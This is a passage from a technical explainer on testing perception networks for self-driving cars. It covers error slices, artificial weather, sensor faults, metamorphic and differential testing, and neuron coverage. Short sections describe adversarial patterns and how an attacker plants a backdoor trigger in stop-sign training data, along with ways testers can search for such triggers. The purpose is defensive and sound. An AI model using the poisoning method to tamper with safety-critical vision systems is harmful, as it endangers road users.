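Here *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the observed errors with and without the tag, *p*₁ is the share of tagged cases that have the property, and *p*₀ is the share of untagged cases that lack it. In the example, the error is (0.20 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.2) / 0.7, or about 0.24, for people with umbrellas and about 0.03 for people without them. The true gap is about 21 percentage points, but the wrong tags made it appear to be 15.

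In general, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by *p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1. This factor is 1 if the tags are perfect and 0 if they are no better than coin tosses. When it is 0, the observed gap disappears, and calculating the true gap would require dividing by zero. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore discard slices for which the factor is close to zero.

The formula also assumes that the tagging errors are independent of the detector's errors. In practice, a dark or blurred image can cause both. Gannamaneni and colleagues have a more complete formula that allows for this, but it needs quantities that take a lot of manual work to estimate, so the search leaves them out. The celebrity photographs show how much this can matter. For women wearing hats, the observed error was 38%, the corrected error 61% and the true error 69%, so the correction helped considerably. For people with hats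 and no beard, the figures were 33%, 69% and 51%, so the correction overshot by 18 points. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimates the safer kind of mistake, but they can do more harm when a team has to decide which of ten slices to spend its money on.

### Which pedestrians the networks missed

The team then tested three networks on pedestrians, two in street scenes and one in scenes along railway lines. They first removed people who appeared small in the image, partly because nobody could tag them reliably and partly because size would have dominated the search. We can therefore conclude little about distant pedestrians from the results. For each network, the table shows the slice with the highest corrected error among its top five. Tag precision is the share of cases with the tag that really had the property.

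| Data | Overall error | Weakest slice | Share of pedestrians | Corrected error | Tag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (streets) | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 14.2% | 22.1% | Not blurry: 48% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 9.2% | 10.5% | Adult: 99%; dark skin: 55% |
| RailSem19 (railways) | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 8.1% | 100% | Young: 42%; dark skin: 56% |

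On BDD100k, the detector plausibly misses partly hidden people more often, and the labels for hidden people came with the data, not from CLIP. The other half of the description, "not blurry", is odd because a sharp image should help detection. This tag appears in all five of the top slices and is the least reliable in that data set. The precisions of "not blurry" and "blurry" are 0.48 and 0.71, so the divisor in the formula is only 0.19.

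Calculating back from the published figures gives a miss rate of about 7% for pedestrians tagged as not blurry and about 5% for the others. The correction raises the 7% to 12.6%. The precision of 0.48 comes from only 60 cut-outs, so it could easily be off by 0.06 in either direction. That alone would put the corrected miss rate anywhere between about 11% and 16%. A tester would do better to drop the blur tag and measure the miss rate for hidden pedestrians directly.

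The Cityscapes results are more troubling because they suggest that the network detects some groups of people less reliably than others. All five top slices include the dark-skin tag. For that tag alone, the corrected error is 5.9%, four times the overall rate. But people who checked the tags agreed with only 55% of them. Gannamaneni and colleagues mention that many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey. CLIP may well tag someone standing in shadow as dark-skinned, and the network may miss that person because of the shadow, in which case the correction fails.

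On the railway data, the top slices mostly involve young people, and the weakest slice has an error of 100%. The paper also gives the gap between this slice and the average, and the two figures are consistent only if the formula produced an error rate of about 110%, which is impossible. The slice contains 173 pedestrians and relies on two tags that are wrong about half the time, so the result doesn't show how often the network misses young people with dark skin.

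These findings are a good reason to test for uneven detection, but they don't measure it. To measure it, several people would have to label pedestrians' age and skin tone by hand, and the team would have to compare pedestrians who are equally visible, at similar distances and in similar light. If a gap remains, the detector has a fault that an average over all pedestrians would not show. If the gap disappears, the fault is probably in how the network handles poor light, which needs a different repair.

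### Testing explanations written in words

Tags can't describe some weaknesses precisely. For example, the tags "bicycle", "partly hidden" and "person" could describe a bicycle behind a person or a person behind a bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, instead uses whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

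The phrases come from two sources. A language model receives a description of the task and lists situations that are likely to cause trouble. A vision-language model describes objects in a sample of the images, and a language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether the phrase applies. Internally, it computes a number for "yes" and another for "no", and the method converts the two into a match score between 0 and 1:

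match score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the numbers are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match score is 0.88. If the phrase describes a real fault, errors should become more common as the match score rises. Zhang and colleagues keep objects with a match score above 0.5, sort them by score, and slide a window along the sorted list. In each window they fit a straight line to error against match score. They accept the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

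Taking the steepest line from many windows can produce a steep slope by chance, especially when the windows are small. Zhang and colleagues give five objects as an example of a minimum window. If five objects have scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector misses only the two with the highest scores, the slope is 30. Larger windows give more stable slopes, but a stricter variant in the same paper seems better. It requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between match score and error, with a p-value below 0.05. It performed about equally well, with a combined score for precision and recall of 0.78 against 0.77.

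To compare methods, the team built a benchmark from the errors that four detectors and one segmentation network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, made on about 12,000 photographs, including 3,769 from KITTI. Three researchers defined 21 weak slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to which slice. Each method ranked objects for a known slice, and the main measure was the fraction of its top ten that belonged to that slice. For detection, the average was 0.73 for GH-ESD and 0.63 for HiBug2.

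GH-ESD's advantage over HiBug2 is larger further down the ranking. It scores 0.78 against 0.77 for the top five objects when HiBug2 uses the same language model, and 0.66 against 0.52 for the top 20. GH-ESD also produced only 102 slices, compared with 3,666 for HiBug2. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's slices to match a known slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The shorter list and higher match rate may matter more than the difference in ranking to a developer who has to read the list.

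The benchmark is easier than real data, though, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the networks' outputs with the right answers wherever an error didn't belong to one of the defined slices. This makes scoring possible, but it also removes the scattered errors that lead a search to the wrong groups. The same team designed both the method and the benchmark, which includes faces and household objects as well as traffic.

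### Choosing which scenes to inspect

Even with a list of likely weaknesses, engineers have limited time to look at images. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, by Hüger (2026) of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes a way to choose which ones to inspect. A language model suggests risky conditions, engineers select and weight them, and a program scores each image by adding up the weights of the conditions it meets. The engineers then inspect the images with the highest scores and report how many images they had for each condition.

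Hüger ranked 1,000 street images by risk to find failures of a small, fast pedestrian detector, with time to inspect only 200. The ranking weighted six conditions: a pedestrian near or behind a vehicle (0.23), night (0.19), small or distant pedestrians (0.15), and glare, crowds and blur, which had lower weights. The "critical failure discovery rate" was 98.5% for the 200 riskiest images, compared with 34.0% for 200 chosen at random.

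Most of this increase follows from how the measure works. An image counts only if the detector misses at least one pedestrian *and* the image meets at least one of the six conditions. Of the 1,000 images, 634 meet none of the conditions, so a random sample can reach only about 37% on average, however many pedestrians the detector misses. The random sample reached 34.0%, which means that 68 images counted out of about 73 that could have, or roughly 93%. All of the selected images could count, and 98.5% did. It is therefore fairer to compare that 98.5% with roughly 93% than with 34%.

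Other figures in the paper point the same way:

| Set of 200 images | Discovery rate | Miss rate per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple rules for picking hard scenes | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk score | 98.5% | 87.3% |

The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the supposedly hardest images. Hüger explains that these images contain more pedestrians and that the detector found somebody in more of these images. Both make sense because the program chose the images by using the detector's own output to recognise small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector overlooks everyone in a scene, none of those three conditions can apply and the image may get a score of zero, so the procedure is likely to skip some of the worst failures.

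The discovery rate is also of little use for telling scenes apart when a detector misses around nine in ten pedestrians, because almost any image with several people will contain a miss. Hüger says that the figures measure the yield of an inspection, not how robust the detector is. A more convincing trial would take its tags from lidar, map data or human labels, use a detector good enough for a car, and count every missed pedestrian, including those in scenes that were not on the list of risks.

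### Slices that look weak by chance

A search that compares thousands of slices will find some with high error rates even if the network has no particular weakness. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians at random. In a slice of 10 pedestrians, the probability of three or more misses, an error rate of at least 30%, is about 1.15%. A search over 10,000 slices of this size would find about 115 with error rates that high.

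Setting a minimum slice size helps, and *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines this with a significance test for each slice. The test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the model did no worse on that slice than on the rest of the data. But even if the model had no real weakness on any slice, a limit of 5% for each test would produce about 500 false alarms in 10,000 tests. The limit therefore has to be stricter when more slices are tested.

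The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. Suppose a tester has searched 1,000 slices and wants to keep that share to 10%. The tester sorts the slices by *p*-value, from smallest to largest. The limit is 0.0001 for the first slice, 0.0002 for the second, and so on. The tester finds the last slice that meets its limit and reports it along with all those before it. Zhang and colleagues checked the rank-correlation version of GH-ESD with this procedure, and its results remained stable.

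Some procedures for limiting false alarms need the full list of tests, which isn't available when a tester keeps trying new slices (groups of cases) and doesn't know when they will stop. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes Slice Finder, a search that doesn't need the list. It starts with a budget for false alarms. Each test uses up part of the budget, and each statistically significant slice adds to it. Slice Finder first tests large slices where the model does much worse than on the other cases, since those differences are the most likely to be real.

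The simplest protection is to search for slices in one half of the data and test them in the other, keeping all frames from a recording in the same half. If the search finds 20 slices, only those 20 need testing, and each can have a significance threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. With an overall miss rate of 5%, a slice with 100 pedestrians in the second half would need at least 13 misses to be confirmed. This also guards against the mistake that Johnson and colleagues found, because the second half includes successes as well as failures. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of a confirmed slice's error rate, which the first half tends to exaggerate.

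A slice that passes this test probably has a real weakness, but the test doesn't identify the cause. Pedestrians with umbrellas are usually out in the rain, so the detector may have trouble with the rain rather than the umbrellas. A slice that fails the test isn't necessarily safe. If it contains only 30 pedestrians and the detector finds all of them, the 3/*n* rule still allows a miss rate of 10%.

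### Groups that are missing from the data

A search can find weaknesses only in recorded cases. The 1,000 images in Hüger's trial included two taken at night and three with glare. His selection picked both night images and none with glare, but two images are far too few to judge how well a detector works in the dark. His procedure requires the report to state this limitation next to the results, and that requirement is probably the most useful part of the procedure.

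Methods that use language models can at least name groups that are missing from the data. GH-ESD proposed "cars occluded severely by trees" as a possible weakness, but the data contained too few examples to test it. HiBug2 takes a known weak slice and replaces one tag with a similar one. For example, if a model does poorly on pedestrians in black coats, HiBug2 might propose pedestrians in navy coats. Chen and colleagues generated 40 slices for one detector this way, and its average performance on them was 64.6% below its overall performance. When they asked GPT for likely weak slices without telling it anything about the detector, the drop was 18%. Both approaches still require images of the new group.

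A list of the groups in the operational design domain, with the number of independent cases and failures for each, shows where test data is missing or sparse. The absence of failures in a group is not evidence that the model handles it well if the group has no cases. If there are too few cases of wheelchair users at night, for example, the team can record or stage more encounters, or generate synthetic images.

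## Testing with altered images and sensor readings

A team with too few recordings in fog can add artificial fog to the ones it made on clear days. The labels still apply because adding fog doesn't move the pedestrians. The two versions of each image differ only in the fog, so if a detector finds a pedestrian in the original but misses her in the altered version, the fog caused the miss. Low accuracy on a slice of the test data is weaker evidence about the cause, because the slice may differ from the rest of the data in several ways.

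### Why a harmless change can alter the output

Abrecht and colleagues call a network brittle if its output can change greatly in response to changes that don't alter the meaning of a scene. In one of their examples, pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey makes the network detect a person.

A network that sorts images into classes divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. The border between two regions is a *decision boundary*. Training moves the boundary until most training images lie on the correct side, but does little to constrain where it lies among other images. Changing a pedestrian's coat may leave the picture far from the boundary, because the training data contain many coats, but adding faint noise may bring it very close.

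A simplified example shows how faint changes add up. Suppose a network multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. For one image the total is 2. Suppose every pixel value then changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person would barely notice. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If every change has the opposite sign to its weight, the total falls by 10 to −8, and the network no longer reports a pedestrian. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in the same way.

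Rain and blur can also remove details that a network relies on more than people do, although they are not aimed at its weights in this way. The amount an image changes is a poor guide to how much the network's performance will drop. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, compared 15 kinds of change. Fog and extra brightness alter the whole image but leave its local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels but drastically reduces performance. On average, their detector did slightly better under the changes that altered pixel values more.

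### Building the test

Testers should choose perturbations from the system's operational design domain. They should test a motorway system with rain, low sun, motion blur, dirt on the lens and a lidar that a bump has knocked out of position. They need to test it with image compression only if the car's cameras compress their images.

Each perturbation then needs severity levels, preferably in physical units. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses a benchmark with three levels, described as minor, medium and severe, which are hard to translate into a limit for a car. Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the Cityscapes street images with artificial fog, instead uses densities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. The contrast that remains at a given distance is

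remaining contrast = e^(−density × distance)

If an object becomes invisible when its contrast falls to 5% of its original value, the three densities correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. A team can compare these distances with weather records and with the conditions in which the system is allowed to drive.

Next, people should look at a sample of the altered images and judge whether the car's camera could have taken them. Real fog hides distant objects first, so a uniform grey layer is unrealistic. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes 20 perturbations that take the geometry of the scene into account for this reason. The reviewers should also check the labels, because rotating or shifting an image moves the pedestrians, and their boxes have to move too. If the fog is so thick that the reviewers cannot find a pedestrian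 either, the network probably missed the pedestrian because of a limit of the camera rather than a fault in the network, and the reviewers should count that miss separately.

The test perturbations must also stay out of training, because a network trained on one program's artificial fog may do well on that fog but badly in real fog. Michaelis and colleagues reserve their 15 perturbations for the final test and provide four others for development.

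The team then runs the network on every image at every level and plots the score against severity. Michaelis and colleagues measured an average precision of 36.4 for Faster R-CNN, an older detector, on the clear Cityscapes images, and 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at the three fog densities. If the specification required at least 25, this detector would just pass at 300 metres of visibility and fail at 150. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar steady decline for four newer detectors on everyday photographs.

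Two numbers summarise such curves. *Mean performance under corruption* is the average score over all perturbations and severity levels, and *relative performance under corruption* divides it by the score on the unaltered images:

relative performance = mean performance under corruption / clean score

A detector that scores 40 on clean data and averages 24 on corrupted data has a relative performance of 60%. Some papers instead report the loss, which is 40% here, and call it relative corruption error.

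Relative performance, the share of its clean score that a detector keeps on altered images, can favour the worse detector. Michaelis and colleagues trained one Faster R-CNN detector only on street images repainted in the style of random paintings, so that it would rely less on texture, and another on both ordinary and repainted images. The first kept 51.5% of its clean score and the second only 47.4%, but the second scored higher on both clean images (36.3 against 28.5) and altered ones (17.2 against 14.7). A report should therefore give the clean score, the altered score and the relative performance, along with the score for each perturbation.

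### What the tests have found

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, an object detector, on artificially corrupted images. It kept 60% of its clean-image score on a public data set of simple photographs, 50% on a harder set and 33% on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. These figures don't predict how it would perform in real bad weather. When the same type of detector was trained on clear-weather recordings from BDD100k, it kept 99% of its score on images tagged as rainy and 85% on snowy ones. A detector trained on daytime images kept 72% at night. Many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads, so the real rain test was too easy, while the artificial test included severe noise that a working camera may never produce.

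Newer camera-only networks still lose a lot of accuracy on altered images. *RESBev* (2026) includes tests of four networks that combine several camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. The table gives their intersection over union, in percent, at the lowest and highest of three levels of artificial snow.

| Network | Clear | Light snow | Heavy snow | Share kept in heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
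| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 22.9 | 12.6 | 23% |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 32.9 | 24.4 | 52% |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 21.2 | 10.5 | 24% |
| LSS | 33.0 | 17.7 | 4.8 | 14% |

In clear weather, SimpleBEV scores nine points higher than the next best of the four networks, but BEVFormer outscores it even in light snow. A team that chose a network by its clear-weather score would pick the wrong one for a snowy region.

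*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports average precisions of 61.0 and 62.2 for two standard lidar-only detectors on cars from KITTI, with one of six perturbations applied to each recording at the fourth of five levels. A single score for all six perturbations is quick to compute but doesn't show which ones lowered the precision.

Most detectors that fuse camera and lidar data do better on average. *MambaFusion* (February 2026) reports that its model scores 74.9 on clean nuScenes recordings and 68.5 on corrupted ones, or 91% of its clean score. But it also reports that the model trails a rival in snow, which degrades both sensors at once and leaves less usable data to fuse.

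*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, September 2026) reports how two existing fusion detectors scored before the attempt to improve them. In the table, "crosstalk" means interference from other cars' lidars.

| Condition | Focals Conv-F on KITTI | MoME on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.9 | 71.2 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 68.5 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 68.6 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 64.0 |
| Lidar crosstalk | 85.8 | 10.8 |
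| Mean over all perturbations | 73.7 | 62.2 |
| Relative performance | 86% | 87% |

The two detectors keep almost the same share of their clean scores, but crosstalk nearly disables MoME and hardly affects Focals Conv-F, while fog does the reverse. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the KITTI scores cover only cars and average five severity levels, while the nuScenes scores cover ten classes at the second level. Within the KITTI column, Focals Conv-F averages 82.7 on 16 of the 20 perturbations and 37.5 on the other four, which are fog, rain, snow and distortion from moving objects. Fog, rain and snow are common on the road, so the overall mean of 73.7 is of little use for deciding where the car may drive.

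### When one of two sensors fails

A fusion detector's score on unaltered data doesn't show whether it can make up for a missing sensor. Thai and colleagues list two fusion detectors, SparseFusion and MoME, that score 71.0 and 71.2 on unaltered data. With the lidar data removed, SparseFusion scores 0.0 and MoME 42.4. With camera views removed, SparseFusion scores 59.7 and MoME 63.2.

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that existing tests usually alter either the camera data or the lidar data, although bad weather can affect both. Its tests therefore add snow, fog or motion blur to both at the same severity. *SB-BEVFusion* also tests small mismatches between the sensors in position or timing, which leave each sensor's data intact.

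In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how sensor problems affect the vehicle's behaviour. They simulated 16 camera problems and eight lidar problems in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. These problems, such as a cracked lens or a shifted lidar, are triggering conditions, and the tests check whether the software can still drive safely with the altered data.

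For each problem, the researchers generated 100 traffic scenarios and ran them with and without the problem. A scenario counted against Apollo only if the car drove safely without the problem and a search found more than five versions of the problem that led to a violation. Violations included collisions, blocking other road users, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. The table shows the average number of scenarios out of 100 with a violation.

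| Problem | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain on the sensor (for the lidar, also snow or mud) | 10.2 | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo relies on lidar for distances, so a tilted lidar puts obstacles in the wrong place. A tilt of one degree moves a point 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. A tilted camera matters much less, because the lidar still provides the correct positions. A broken lens was the most harmful camera problem, with 34.2 violations, while mist on the lens caused almost none. When the colour balance shifted towards red, Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red ones, and when it shifted towards yellow, Apollo mistook yellow lights for green.

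Because a search picked the worst versions of each problem, the numbers measure how many scenarios could go wrong, not how often they would do so on the road. The team then recreated some of the violations with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes as road users. On average, 60% recurred with a partly covered lens, about 80% with a tilted or displaced lidar, and 92% with a strong light shining on both sensors.

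### Comparing two outputs when the right answer is unknown

*Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between two outputs, so it suits end-to-end driving models, for which there is often no single right answer. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates the method with a program that calculates sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that the program's outputs for 0.7 and −0.7 differ only in sign. For a steering model, a suitable relation is that adding light rain to an image of a straight, empty road should hardly change the steering angle.

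In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three models from a public competition, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which turn camera images into steering angles. They added rain or fog to the images, changed their brightness, or blurred, shifted or rotated them. They also combined these changes, choosing the combinations by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate.

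Requiring identical angles would cause many false alarms, so DeepTest allows a tolerance:

(human's angle − model's angle on the altered image)² ≤ *λ* × mean squared error on the original images

This relation needs a known answer for the altered image, which is the angle that the human driver chose for the original. A purely metamorphic test would instead compare the model's angles for the two images.

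With *λ* = 5, the tolerance is generous. The models express angles as a fraction of the maximum, 25 degrees. Chauffeur has a mean squared error of 0.06, so DeepTest reports an altered image only if the squared error exceeds 0.3, which is an error of 0.55, or almost 14 degrees. It still reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours. The team looked through them and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms.

| Change to the image | Reported | Judged to be false alarms |
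|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 |
| Rain | 741 | 23 |
| Combinations | 820 | 46 |
| Single changes, such as blur or shifts | 330 | 27 |

The 6,339 reports are not all separate faults. Rambo produced 4,112 of them in fog, and one weakness could explain nearly all of those. The count also depends heavily on the tolerance *λ*. Raising *λ* from 1 to 10 cuts the reports for rain from 6,133 to 63. A count therefore means little on its own, but comparing two models under the same tolerance makes sense.

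DeepTest also filters single changes, keeping one only if the model's mean squared error on the altered images is within 0.03 of its error on the originals. The filter is meant to exclude changes such as large rotations, after which the human driver's steering angle may no longer be correct. But it also excludes any change that greatly increases the model's error on most images, which is the worst kind of brittleness. People can avoid this by checking, before anyone runs the model, which changes leave the correct angle the same.

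A detector that misses a pedestrian both with and without rain still passes a metamorphic test, because the test checks only whether the two results agree. These tests can therefore add to a labelled test set but not replace it.

### Detections that flicker

Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so they provide a natural test of brittleness. Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector may detect an object in only some frames of a short sequence, or with widely varying confidence. This makes objects harder to follow for the *tracker*, the program that links detections over time and may use them to estimate an object's speed.

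The miss rate doesn't capture flicker. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for ten frames, and 1 stands for a detection and 0 for a miss:

Detector A: 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1

Detector B: 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1

Both detectors miss her in 20% of frames. Detector A finds her two frames late and then detects her in every remaining frame, so it switches between missing and finding her once in nine steps, a switch rate of 11%. Detector B switches four times, a rate of 44%. Which detector is safer depends on whether the tracker can bridge a one-frame gap and how much a two-frame delay matters. A useful report includes the distance at first detection, the switch rate and the longest gap after first detection.

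A tester can also look for gaps in detection without labeled data. If the detector reports a cyclist in the first and third of three consecutive frames but not in the second, someone should check the second frame. Confidence scores are also worth recording, because a score that wavers between 0.49 and 0.51 makes the detection repeatedly appear and disappear at a threshold of 0.5.

Perturbations in video must be realistic from one frame to the next. A spot of mud stays in place on the lens, while sensor noise differs in every frame. A program that moves the mud in each frame creates flicker that no real camera would produce.

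### Disagreement between models as a warning

Another way to find suspicious inputs is to run several networks and see where they disagree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of this method with five detectors at NIST, the US standards institute. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The team varied the fog, rain, clouds and sun position, and placed objects in front of the sign or altered it, first in 972 scenarios and then in 1,056 harsher ones.

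At each distance, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five confidence scores, counting scores below 0.20 as zero. The mean had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and not fall below that level afterwards. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions. In clear weather, with an ambulance hiding part of the sign, the mean was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, the mean rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 three metres closer and then recovered. Such a drop could make a car stop braking when it should continue.

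The standard deviation was often large in these cases, so disagreement did point to difficult scenes. But it is zero both when all five models are certain of the sign and when all five miss it. In one clear-weather test, the team changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture. As the car approached, the mean fell from about 0.65 to 0.15, and the standard deviation shrank because the models agreed on the wrong answer. All five had learned from the same photographs, which makes shared faults more likely. Disagreement is a good way to choose images for people to inspect, but it can miss errors that all the models make.

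The pass mark is too lenient in rain. By Vassilev and colleagues' formula, a car with a reaction time of one second needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet, but they kept the pass mark at 25.55 metres in every scenario. They also made a few recordings with a real car, which showed the same general decline in poor conditions.

### Patterns chosen by an attacker

*Adversarial patterns* include conspicuous patches on signs and faint noise that an attacker computes for the whole image. In the simplified example above, each change in the computed noise has the opposite sign to its weight, and together the changes moved the total a thousand times further than random noise of the same strength. Random perturbations would almost never produce this pattern.

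*RESBev* includes one such attack. At the mildest of three strengths, it lowered SimpleBEV's score from 55.7 to 14.7, and at the strongest, to 8.0. This shows that a network that scores well on unaltered images can depend on details that mean nothing to people. The attack alters the camera's data directly, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could do the same on a street, where a printed patch would have to work from many distances and angles and in changing light.

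Testers should report results from deliberate attacks separately from those for rain or blur. A risk calculation can include how often it rains, but an attacker chooses the time and place. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, since a better search may find one that works. Only a proof, which has its own limits, can show that no change up to a given size will cause a failure.

### Planted triggers

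Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to a few hundred training pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, but also to treat the mark as indicating a speed limit. On pictures without the mark, it behaves much like a network that hasn't been tampered with.

A normal test set can't reveal this. If none of its 20,000 images contains the mark, the fault never appears, and adding 20,000 similar images or applying rain or blur would not help. If the test images come from the same tampered source, some may contain the mark, but they will have the wrong labels, so the test will count the network's wrong answers as correct.

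Testers can look for a planted trigger by inspecting the training data for a recurring mark or for images whose labels differ from those of similar images. A carmaker that buys a trained network may not have access to this data, but it can search the network itself. For each label, a program looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to many different images. If most labels require a pattern that covers 10% of the image and "speed limit" requires one that covers only 0.5%, the network may contain a trigger for "speed limit".

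This search works best for small, fixed marks and for networks that give each image one label. It is less reliable if the trigger is faint and spread over the whole picture, is an everyday object such as a certain hat, or makes a detector overlook an object instead of mislabelling it. It also produces false alarms, because untampered networks have adversarial patterns too, some of them small. Researchers usually measure success on triggers they planted themselves, but an attacker who knows the method can choose a different kind. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence only against the kinds of trigger it can detect. Keeping records of who collected and labelled the training data is at least as important as searching.

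## Generating failing inputs automatically

In tests that add rain or blur to images, a person chooses the changes and a program applies them. A program can also choose the changes itself, using the network's response to one image to decide how to change the next. This can find failures that nobody thought to test for. The program needs a way to recognise a failure without a person labelling every new image, and a way to decide what to try next.

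### Making models disagree

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoided the need to label test inputs by using *differential testing*, which runs several programs built for the same task on the same input and looks for disagreement. If two networks steer left on a bend and a third steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong. Engineers already used this method on compilers and PDF viewers.

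DeepXplore starts with an unlabelled image, the *seed*, on which all the models agree. It picks one model at random and changes the image so that this model drops the shared answer while the others keep it. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. A single formula combines the two goals:

objective = other models' total confidence in the original answer − *λ*₁ × chosen model's confidence in it + *λ*₂ × output of the unused neuron

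Suppose three networks classify an image of a stop sign. Their confidence that it is a stop sign is 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80. The program has picked the third network, and the unused neuron's output is 0.2. With *λ*₁ = 1 and *λ*₂ = 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for images, the objective is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.80 + 0.02 = 1.02.

The program then calculates the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the objective would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses much the same calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the image. If the program could use the gradient to change every pixel freely, it would produce the kind of faint noise an attacker computes, so DeepXplore allows only certain changes. The program can make the whole image brighter or darker, cover one rectangle, or add small dark patches that resemble dirt on the lens.

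If only brightness may change, the program averages the gradient over all the pixels. A negative average means that darkening the image should raise the objective, so the program darkens every pixel by the same amount and runs the networks again. The confidences might now be 0.88, 0.89 and 0.70, and the neuron's output 0.3, which raises the objective to 1.10. The program repeats this step until the third network no longer reports a stop sign.

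Pei and colleagues tested their tool, DeepXplore, on three versions of DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. Using 2,000 seed images for each version, DeepXplore found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images on which the models disagreed. Finding the first disagreement took about half a second on a laptop. One model correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

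These runs allowed only changes in brightness. Overall brightness is a single number, so a program that tried 20 brightness levels would probably have found most of the same disagreements without gradients. The gradient is more useful for placing patches, which can go anywhere in the picture. The number of disagreements can also overstate the number of faults because, as Pei and colleagues point out, tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause.

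For steering models, the tester also has to set a tolerance for differences in angle, as in DeepTest, because two angles are almost never identical. Even a large difference may be harmless if there is more than one good path.

### When all the models are wrong

Differential testing can't find a mistake that all the models make. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor problem because developers usually build and train their networks independently. If three networks each miss a certain kind of pedestrian 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian only 0.1% of the time. But if they learned from the same recordings, with no wheelchair users in them, all three may miss nearly every wheelchair user.

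The three driving models in the experiment were far from independent, because they were variants of one design and were all trained on the same public set of about 101,000 images. In the NIST test, the five stop-sign detectors that were trained on the same photographs also came to give the same wrong answer.

Shared faults can make the correct model look faulty. Suppose all three networks fail to detect a woman in a wheelchair, and the program darkens the image until one of them detects her. The models now disagree, and a majority vote, which Pei and colleagues suggest for labelling new images automatically, would wrongly label the image as having nobody in it. A person should therefore check the image before anyone blames a model or uses the majority's answer as a label.

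The method also works poorly on models that are nearly identical. In a test on handwritten digits, the program found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two networks whose training data differed by one image. When the data differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average to find one. Comparing a network with a lightly retrained version of itself may therefore reveal little, even if both have serious faults.

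### Neuron coverage

DeepXplore's second goal, activating unused neurons, has had more influence than its first. Its measure for this, *neuron coverage*, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. If a test set activates 7 neurons out of 10, its coverage is 70%. Pei and colleagues introduced the measure as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests have run. DeepTest used neuron coverage to choose its combinations of changes.

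A network with ten neurons is enough to show what can go wrong. Neuron 1 responds to upright shapes, neuron 2 to dark clothing and neuron 3 to dark vehicles. Each outputs 1 if it is active and 0 if not. The network reports a pedestrian if this score is above zero:

score = neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2 − 0.6 × neuron 3

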